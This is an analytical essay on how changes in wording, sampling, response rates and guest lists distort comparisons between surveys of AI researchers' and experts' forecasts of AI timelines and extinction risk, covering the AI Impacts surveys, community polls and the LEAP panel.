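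Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly, so the analyst must choose a type of curve and a measure of fit. His preferred summary treats the questions on tasks and occupations as being about the same event, and reports the median expert instead of the average curve. According to an automatically generated summary posted under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that expert sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original analysis had a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The results differ although no respondent had changed an answer, and part of the difference must come from including the occupation forecasts,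 for which the original analysis gave a date of 2116.

The pooled figure is better if the questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event, because a date from either question alone would then depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. If respondents understand the questions as describing different milestones, the pooled date describes neither.

The reanalysis changes the level of the forecasts, so its dates can't be compared with those published for other waves. Someone who compared Adamczewski's 2023 figures with the original 2022 date of 2060 might conclude that researchers had started to expect advanced AI later. A fair comparison applies the same method to every wave. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who worked on the original analysis, announced the new one in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and anyone can use Adamczewski's code.

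The organisers also handled awkward answers differently in 2022 and 2023. When someone wrote that a milestone would "never" happen, in 2022 they entered the longest time that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they entered 100 million years. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made no difference to the 2023 results. The organisers excluded about 4% of the milestone answers in 2022 and nearly 8% in 2023, mostly because an answer was incomplete or because its probabilities fell over time, though the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later.

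Small choices of this kind could explain why the 2022 date for HLMI is 2059 in AI Impacts' first report and 2060 in the journal paper. Portfolio, reporting on the 2024 wave, also gives 2059, and the journal paper describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years, which implies 2059. Grace and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They may have cleaned or fitted the data slightly differently the second time, or rounded up, since 37 years from the middle of 2022 is the middle of 2059. The choice hardly affects the shift between 2022 and 2023, which is 12 years using 2059 and 13 using 2060.

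### Example odds and tiny probabilities

The most extreme wording effect on estimates of AI risk comes from outside the researcher survey. In a 2023 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who were asked without the example odds or that answer format. A fall of six orders of magnitude turns 5% into 1 in 20 million. The example odds and the answer format changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

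If AI researchers responded in the same way, their median of 5% or 10% would say little about how likely they think extinction is. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might exist among researchers, but think that technical knowledge and training with numbers may make them less susceptible. In the *FAQ*, Grace gives several more reasons for doubt:

- A person who really believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5.
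- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high figures, which are hard to read as clumsy attempts at a tiny one.
- As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and have presumably come across other small probabilities along the way, don't give lower estimates. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it.

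The point about round numbers is the most convincing, because it applies directly to the median. The comparison by amount of thought is weaker, since people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. One of their supporting figures also looks wrong. They report that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, as did 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Only 38% of the whole sample gave it at least a 10% chance, so if those figures were right, almost none of the roughly 1,000 other respondents could have given it that much.

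None of the three extinction questions includes example odds, so this effect gives more reason to doubt the level of researchers' estimates than the change between waves. The organisers could measure it directly in the next wave by giving a random half of respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format, preferably each to a separate group.

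## Checking whether the researcher samples are comparable

The wording of the researcher survey has hardly changed since 2016, but the organisers have changed where they recruit respondents and, in the 2024 wave, whose answers they keep. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 waves both went to researchers who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the organisers added a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

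| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | Two | Two | Six | Six |
| Year of publication | Recent | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Authors invited | – | A random half | All with an address | – |
| Invitations | – | About 4,300 (calculated) | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 19,874 |
| Payment | – | – | $50 | – |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | Somewhat above 2023 | 17% | 15% | 10% |
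| Finished the survey | – | 73% | 95% | – |
| Removed as invited in error | – | None reported | None reported | 472 |
| Respondents analysed | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |

In 2022, the organisers invited only half of the authors because they split the email addresses with another survey. A random half should have the same opinions as the whole, so this affects only the sample size.

Payment is harder to dismiss as a source of difference between the samples. In 2023 the organisers offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and the paid group replied so much more often that the organisers extended the offer to everyone. AI Impacts says in its methodology FAQ that it has experimented with different payment amounts over the years. A reward attracts people who would otherwise ignore a survey on a subject that doesn't interest them. If the reward was larger in 2023 than in 2022, the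 2023 sample may have included more researchers who seldom think about AI risk, and average concern could have fallen for that reason alone.

### People invited in error

The 472 people removed in 2024 made up 23% of respondents. Such mistakes are easy to make because a search by name can find someone else with the same name. In 2023 the organisers took names from publications and searched for matching email addresses in those papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere.

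It's unclear whether earlier waves contained similar mistakes. Grace and colleagues list the answers they excluded in 2022 and 2023, mostly for being incomplete or illogical, and none were excluded because the respondent had been invited by mistake. Either the earlier address lists had far fewer errors, or the samples still include people who were invited by mistake.

If people included by mistake stayed in the sample, they could have distorted the trend. The share of respondents giving extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance rose from 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Suppose 23% of the 2023 respondents were also included by mistake, and 51% of the real authors already gave such an answer that year. To produce the observed 46.5%, about 31% of the others must have given that answer, since 0.77 × 51 + 0.23 × 31 ≈ 46.5. That 20-point gap would be large, but nobody has published the answers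 of the 472 people included by mistake. Publishing the 2024 results with and without them would settle most of the question.

The 10% response rate counts everyone who replied, including those excluded. If wrong addresses were as common among the invitations as among the replies, the rate for real authors is still about 10%. If nearly all the invitations reached the right people, it is 8%.

### Two venues or six

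The 2023 respondents can be split into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who came only from the four new venues. Grace and colleagues put the first group at 58%, or 1,895 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey. Because 492 of those 3,270 answered nothing, the share among actual respondents may be slightly different.

The two groups gave very similar forecasts. For 35 of the 38 milestones compared, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance of success were less than seven months apart. The gap was three months for HLMI but 6.3 years for full automation of labour. The new venues therefore can't explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

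But all 38 items in the published comparison are about timing. None are about risk or safety research, although the paper describes the two groups as having similar opinions in general. The comparison therefore can't show directly whether the change in sample contributed to the main fall in the series. The share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 48%, the share among the newcomers would have to be 24% to bring the average down to 38%. Two groups that agree so closely about dates probably don't differ that much about risk, but a smaller difference could still account for part of the fall.

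### Respondents who left partway

The change in completion rate is a more serious problem for the same comparison. Everyone was supposed to get the question about the long-run effects of HLMI. In 2022, only 76% of respondents answered it (559 of 738), compared with 97% in 2023 (2,704 of 2,778).

If most of the quarter who did not answer in 2022 were unconcerned, the survey would have overstated concern that year. In the extreme case, none of the nonrespondents would have given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance. The shares giving that answer would then be 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, and the fall would disappear. If 28% of the 2022 nonrespondents would have given that answer, the 2022 share would be 43%, and the fall would be about half its published size.

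AI Impacts makes a similar worst-case calculation for the extinction questions in 2023. It assumes that the least concerned 5% of respondents left early and that the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. This is a good defence of the 2023 median, but it doesn't apply to 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish, or to comparisons between the two waves.

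People may have left the survey simply because they were busy or bored, and a $50 reward would give them a reason to continue. If those who left in 2022 had the same views as those who stayed, the fall is real. The organisers could look for evidence of this in the earlier answers of those who left.

### Who replied in 2023

To find out who was missing, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. They used public information to look up each person's gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer.

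| Group | Presence among respondents | Answers on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% overall |
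| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as average | Median of 10% for those with a first degree from Asia, against 5% for North America and Europe |

These gaps in participation are fairly large, but women made up only about a tenth of the authors, and the other groups involved answered much like everyone else. If anything, the shortage of respondents in Asia would make the survey understate concern.

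Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people and those keen to be heard. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior people, though seniority made little difference to the answers. Mitchell also objected that the organisers leave out the conferences devoted to AI ethics. None of the waves included those conferences, so the omission affects the level of concern in every wave but doesn't by itself create a trend.

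A comparison of public profiles can't show whether, among researchers with the same job, age and country, those worried about AI were more likely to reply. Suppose only 30% of invited authors would put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. To produce the 47% that the survey found for the general version of the question, those authors would have had to reply about twice as often as the others. That would be a large difference, but the table implies that people outside industry replied at least one and a half times as often as people in industry, so differences approaching that size do occur.

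The best evidence against such an effect is indirect. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little about the subject still gave a median of 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't be responsible for the 5% median, though they could still have raised the mean. This test also can't account for people who stayed away because they thought the survey was alarmist.

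### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions but wanted careful analysis of each risk instead of a survey about how much to worry.

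His complaint that the survey assumes HLMI applies to the question on HLMI's long-run effects, but not to the extinction questions, where a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero. The assumption has also been in the survey since 2016, so it can't easily explain a change between waves. His refusal also gives a reason to doubt the sample, because if many sceptics refuse as he did, the remaining respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole.

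The AI Impacts FAQ answers this second point without naming Dietterich. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the last of those mentioned extinction. AI Impacts argues that if the subject of extinction put people off, many more would have quit when they reached the later questions about it.

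The vague invitation can hide the topic only from people who don't already know the survey. Dietterich evidently knew it, since he said the questions were slanted "as in previous years". The invitation also linked to earlier waves and named some of the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. With each combination, 8–9% of recipients responded before reminders. She concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, since a logo could attract some researchers and repel as many others.

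AI Impacts has a little evidence on how common refusals like Dietterich's are. In 2024 the organisers let people say why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 did, and 2 of them said they expected such research to have harmful consequences, including drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of more immediate ones. Grace thinks this suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, but that the true figure is probably lower.

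Such refusals could change the results slightly. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share would fall to 53% and the median would stay at 5%. If 2 in 12 non-respondents were such sceptics, the share would be just under 50% and the median would drop below 5%. Twelve people are far too few to choose between these cases. In either case, a substantial minority would still give a chance of 10% or more.

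### When refusals become more common

Grace and colleagues note that recipients are increasingly likely to recognise the survey, because earlier waves received a lot of publicity and many researchers have taken part before. Sceptics may therefore find the survey easier to avoid with each wave, which would distort the trend.

The response rate fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, which could account for the apparent rise in concern. Counting all the addresses in both years, about 14 people replied per 100 invitations in 2023 and 10 in 2024. About 6.5 of the 14 put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 5.1 of the 10. Suppose the only change was that four people per 100 stopped replying. If 35% of them would have put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 51% of the ten who still replied, the lower response rate would explain the whole rise. Nothing shows that this happened, but it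 would require only a moderate difference of opinion between the two groups.

Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers may be more willing to spend a quarter of an hour predicting AI's progress. If more of them replied to later surveys, the results could hide a real rise in concern.

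### The same venues, different researchers

Even if a survey always used the same conferences and everyone responded, its respondents would change between waves because AI conferences have grown quickly. The 2022 half-sample implies that about 8,700 authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 had usable addresses. The 2016 survey received 352 responses at a response rate above 15%, which implies fewer than 2,400 invitations. If the organisers wrote to everyone they could find in 2016, the number of reachable authors at these two conferences more than tripled between the two waves.

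Growth on that scale brings in many newcomers, who seem to be somewhat more worried. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their field and 48% of those with at least twenty. If half of the respondents were newcomers with less than five years, about 61% of them must have given that answer. A rise in newcomers from 50% to 70% of the sample would then add about 1.4 points to the overall share, even if nobody changed their mind.

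Portfolio reports that the organisers think the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A researcher who moves from a university to such a company may drop out of the sample just when they start working on the systems the survey covers.

The similar medians for industry and academia in 2023 don't show how a fall in the share of frontier researchers would affect the trend, because "industry" includes everyone from frontier developers to firms that make medical software. If frontier researchers fell from 10% to 5% of the sample and their average risk estimate was 20 points higher or lower than everyone else's, the mean would shift by 1 point. To detect a shift like this, the organisers would need to record employers in every wave and invite frontier researchers through another route.

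### Different surveys on one chart

Drift within one survey is slight compared with the differences between surveys that someone might join into a single trend line. Such a line might start with the 2012 and 2013 questionnaire reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, because it used the term HLMI and asked for the probabilities of five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, as the researcher survey does. But its HLMI only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than the researcher survey's requirement of every task. The questionnaire also went to four very different groups.

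| Group | Replies | Mean chance of an "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |
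| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, most of whom had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise. If a chart starts with the overall mean of 18% and continues with the researcher survey's 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, concern appears to have halved in about a decade. If it starts with the most cited authors, concern appears to rise from 8% to 14% and then fall to 9%. Both charts combine results from different groups of people, so neither shows how concern changed within one group.

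For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 and 2022 waves. They received 524 replies to 2,652 invitations, a response rate of 20%. The matching venues don't make the survey much easier to compare with those waves, because AI Impacts warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The new wording could account for their lower median for an extremely bad outcome.

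Other surveys differ in nearly every respect. Grace and colleagues summarise two from 2022, one of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues and one of forecasters and experts by Karger and colleagues, and a 2023 survey of computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports a study from late 2025 in which experts answered questions in three rounds. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 researchers, which is probably the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, since the size fits.

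| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | 88 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 on existential risk in general | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for existential-risk experts |
| Michael and colleagues | 327 of 6,323 computational linguists | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
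| Generation Lab | 216 computer science professors | Optimism about where AI will end up | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Main concern, in an open question | 3% named existential risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI experts | Chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |

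Several of these results look misleadingly similar to items in the researcher survey. The linguists' 36% is close to the 38% of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023. But the linguists were judging whether a catastrophe was plausible, and someone can call an event plausible while giving it a 1% chance. The linguists' participation rate was also only about 5%. In the 2025 expert study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cause such a loss without affecting humanity's future.

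The 3% figure in the study of 4,000 researchers reflects only people's main concern, so it doesn't contradict the researcher survey. AI Impacts also criticises the methods of O'Donovan and colleagues, noting that the response rate was 4%, that it is unclear how they chose whom to invite, and that they excluded about 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it is not impartial, but these features would make the results hard to compare with those of any other survey.

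Surveys on this subject began long before most charts of them do. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie described in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The poll shows that such worries were not new in the 2010s, but nobody could measure a trend from it.

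### How far apart two populations can be

Karger and colleagues found a twelvefold difference between superforecasters' and existential-risk experts' answers to the same question in the same study. The 2026 Harvard audience resembled AI researchers even less. They had come to hear MIRI president Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares also ran the survey, with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the discussion.

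Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023.

Some of this 34-point gap must come from the question, which told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The event, which lasted about an hour, raised the same people's mean by only 6 points. Self-selection probably matters more. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The audience was mostly older people from outside the university and was polled two years later, but attending a talk with that title strongly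 suggests an interest in the subject.

A few such people can noticeably affect a survey of researchers. If respondents with views like the Harvard audience's grew from 5% to 10% of the sample, the mean risk estimate would rise by about 1.7 percentage points. Between 2023 and 2024, the mean estimate on the general version of the extinction question actually rose by 2.1 points.

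## Using polls of forum readers, invited leaders and standing expert panels

A few unusually worried respondents can shift the average of a large researcher survey by a point or two. They matter much more in a poll of a few dozen people, and many polls of the AI safety and effective altruism communities are that small. Surveys of website readers are larger, but a site's readership can change quickly.

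### Forum readers

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now called Astral Codex Ten, have both surveyed their readers many times. Several LessWrong surveys in the 2010s asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, with "unfriendly AI" as one option. The share choosing AI doesn't show how likely readers think an AI disaster is. Someone who puts AI at 2% and every other danger at 1% gives the same answer as someone who puts AI at 60%. The share can also fall if a pandemic or war makes another danger more vivid, even if nobody thinks AI has become safer.

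Growth in readership can change a poll's results even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a blog has 1,000 readers and half of them are worried about AI. Its essays on politics then attract 3,000 new readers, of whom a fifth are worried. The worried share falls from 50% to 27.5% even though nobody has changed their mind, and the number of worried readers rises from 500 to 1,100. If news about AI brings in the new readers instead, the worried share will probably rise.

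As with the EA Survey, the organisers have no list of all readers to weight the answers against. They can ask when each person started reading and compare only those who started before the first survey. This removes newcomers, but readers who got tired of hearing about AI and left will still be missing.

### Invited leaders

A leaders' poll draws on the people invited to a meeting, and the organisers draw up a new guest list each time. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or fund the effective altruism movement's central projects. The organisers chose guests with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding, and some were invited because they worked in communications or fundraising.

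On average, these guests thought AI should get 26.8% of the movement's resources over the next five years, ahead of global health at 15.7% and farm animal welfare at 14.7%. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%, so replacing one guest could move the average by up to 1.6 points. The guests gave all longtermist causes combined an average of 45.2%, compared with 38.9% from highly engaged respondents to the 2024 EA Survey.

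The forum had also met in 2023, when guests answered the same questions about AI safety. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas was more than a point lower in 2024. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but Rethink Priorities warns that it could reflect a different set of guests. Replacing 10 of the 25 guests with people who scored the statement 2.5 points lower would have cut the average by one point. The p-value only shows that two random samples from the same population would rarely differ this much, and the organisers didn't choose guests at random.

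The guests' support for AI looks flat over a longer period. AI received a similar share of resources in a 2019 survey of the movement's leaders, while global health's share rose from 10.9% in 2019 to 16.2% in 2024 and farm animal welfare's rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. (Both 2024 figures are about 3% higher than those given earlier in the same write-up, perhaps because the comparison left out small categories that the 2019 survey didn't have and scaled up the rest.) AI's ratings rose strongly among EA Survey respondents over those years. Leaders may have adopted AI as a priority earlier than other members, or a guest list chosen for branding and funding may have hidden a rise.

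### Five guests out of 59

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked guests to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so strictly these are estimates of the risk from all causes, although many comments were about AI.

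If five guests are replaced, the mean changes by

5 × (average answer of the new five − average answer of the old five) / 59

Replacing five people who said 10% with five who said 70% raises the mean by 5 × 60 / 59, or 5.1 points. Replacing five who said 80% with five who said 20% lowers it by the same amount. The mean for the same meeting could therefore have been 29% or 39%, depending on five invitations. With the most extreme answers actually given, the shift would be 7.6 points. Swapping five guests at random for five others with a similar spread of views would typically move the mean by only 1.3 points, so the main risk is a change in invitation policy.

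Some people in the field objected to calling the guests "leaders and key thinkers". One critic thought the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, which he guessed covered about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also noted that widely read memos for the event had argued for more attention to AI-enabled takeovers by humans, which was then the guests' top candidate for extra resources. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards certain views, but thought many had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic listed five other groups with their own outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about half of the five were decently represented.

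The guests' priorities didn't follow directly from their estimates of the risk. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they averaged −0.14 on whether to put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people didn't intend. They averaged +0.78 for preventing humans from using AI to take over. Like the researcher survey's question on safety research, this one was about changes from the current level. Some guests may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for another. Guests who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned AI takeover, while the others leaned clearly towards fewer. Inviting more people who expect such AI soon could therefore make the average positive.

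### The 2021 survey of safety researchers

Even with a fixed list of invited people, the results still depend on who replies, and most may not. In May 2021, an employee of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. Only 44 replied, and none of them named DeepMind as their employer. One question was how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean 40%.

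These figures were higher than most earlier estimates, including those from a 2020 survey of a similar group, which had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. The 2020 question should have produced higher answers, because it covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse.

Part of the 17-point gap between the means comes from MIRI staff. They were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020, and those five gave a mean of 80%. Without them, the 2021 mean would be about 35%. Another 17 people didn't name an employer and may have included more MIRI staff. Leaving out all 17 as well brings the mean down to 28%.

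Self-selection could explain the whole gap only if it was strong. For all 117 people on the list to average 23%, the 73 who didn't reply would have to average about 13%, less than a third of the respondents' mean. The survey's sender thought his well-known view that the risk was high might have influenced respondents, as might a recent online discussion in which he had argued for that view.

The questionnaires also differed. The 2020 survey listed 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. In 2021 respondents gave their own number, but they could interpret "drastically less" differently. The person who sent the survey would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, while the philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for the loss of most of that value.

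Some people may also have been reluctant to report high estimates. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65%, for fear of making the community look weird. If high estimates become more respectable over time, reported risk can rise because people are more willing to say what they already thought.

Anyone who wants a trend among AI safety insiders will be tempted to join these surveys together.

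| Survey | People answering | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, safety and strategy researchers | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 2021, safety and strategy researchers | 44 | Drastic loss of future value because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| 2026, summit guests | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

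Each row has a different question and way of choosing people, so the table can't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Those differences could explain why insiders appear to have become far more worried within a year and then slightly less worried by 2026.

### A panel chosen for its influence

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys largely the same people each time. It began in June 2025 and was due to run for three years, with a survey roughly every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers recruited 339 experts of the kind policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They also survey superforecasters and members of the public.

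The panel therefore represents influential people in several fields, not AI researchers specifically, and more than a third of its experts work on policy. People who are recruited may not answer every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number who responded in August and September 2025.

| Group | On the panel | Answered wave 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% |
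| Industry professionals | 76 | 57 | 75% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| Policy specialists | 119 | 97 | 82% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| General public | About 1,400 | 1,022 | 73% |

The shares assume that the panel had already reached the size reported that November. They are far higher than the 10–17% response rates of recent researcher surveys, but those surveys approached strangers, whereas LEAP's members had already agreed to take part. Industry professionals answered least often among the experts, though this probably made little difference to the forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on the AI progress questions showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups could still disagree about the dangers of AI.

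### The latest estimates of catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

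| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That matches the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate is more than 12 times as high in the rapid scenario. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

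The 10% in the last column equals the median for extinction or disempowerment in the 2024 researcher survey, but the two figures measure different things. LEAP's figure covers a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction. It does not cover a peaceful but permanent loss of human control, which the researcher survey would count. LEAP's 10% also applies only if progress is rapid.

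Estimates were much higher for a less severe outcome. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's estimate was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

These were the panel's first published estimates of catastrophe on this scale, so they don't yet form a trend. LEAP changes its subject from wave to wave, and the next wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits. If the organisers repeat the conditional questions, they will be able to distinguish worry about faster progress from worry that a given scenario is more dangerous. An expert who comes to expect faster progress,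 but thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before, will give the same conditional answers.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

To combine the two conditional estimates into one overall figure, a reader needs to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The obvious number to use is from the panel's first wave, in which the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. This figure is reported in the original version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, copies of which are still online.

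The experts had predicted a share of votes, not that probability. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, as Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The two numbers can differ, since a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

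Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a share b will choose "rapid" anyway. The expert's best forecast of the average vote share is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p = (s − b) / (a − b)

An expert who answers 23% might expect 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens. Their own probability of rapid progress is then 8/65, or about 12%, if they expect 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, but 18/75, or 24%, if they expect only 5% to. The survey didn't ask for either of these expectations, so nobody can work back from the published answer to what the experts believed.

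One of the paper's co-authors defended the question by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers will still be able to count the panel's votes and score each forecast. By early December 2025, though, the institute had reworded the paper and its online announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

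The correction fixed the description but left the answers unchanged. At least one superforecaster said he had answered as if the question were about the probability, and others may have done the same. If the institute repeats the question, panelists who have followed the dispute may read it more carefully and give different answers without having changed their views.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that make coffee and AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and that there was no option for near-stagnation. The co-author replied that "best matching" covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critics worried that such an ambitious starting point would pull the answers upwards, but only a test with different scenarios could show whether it did.

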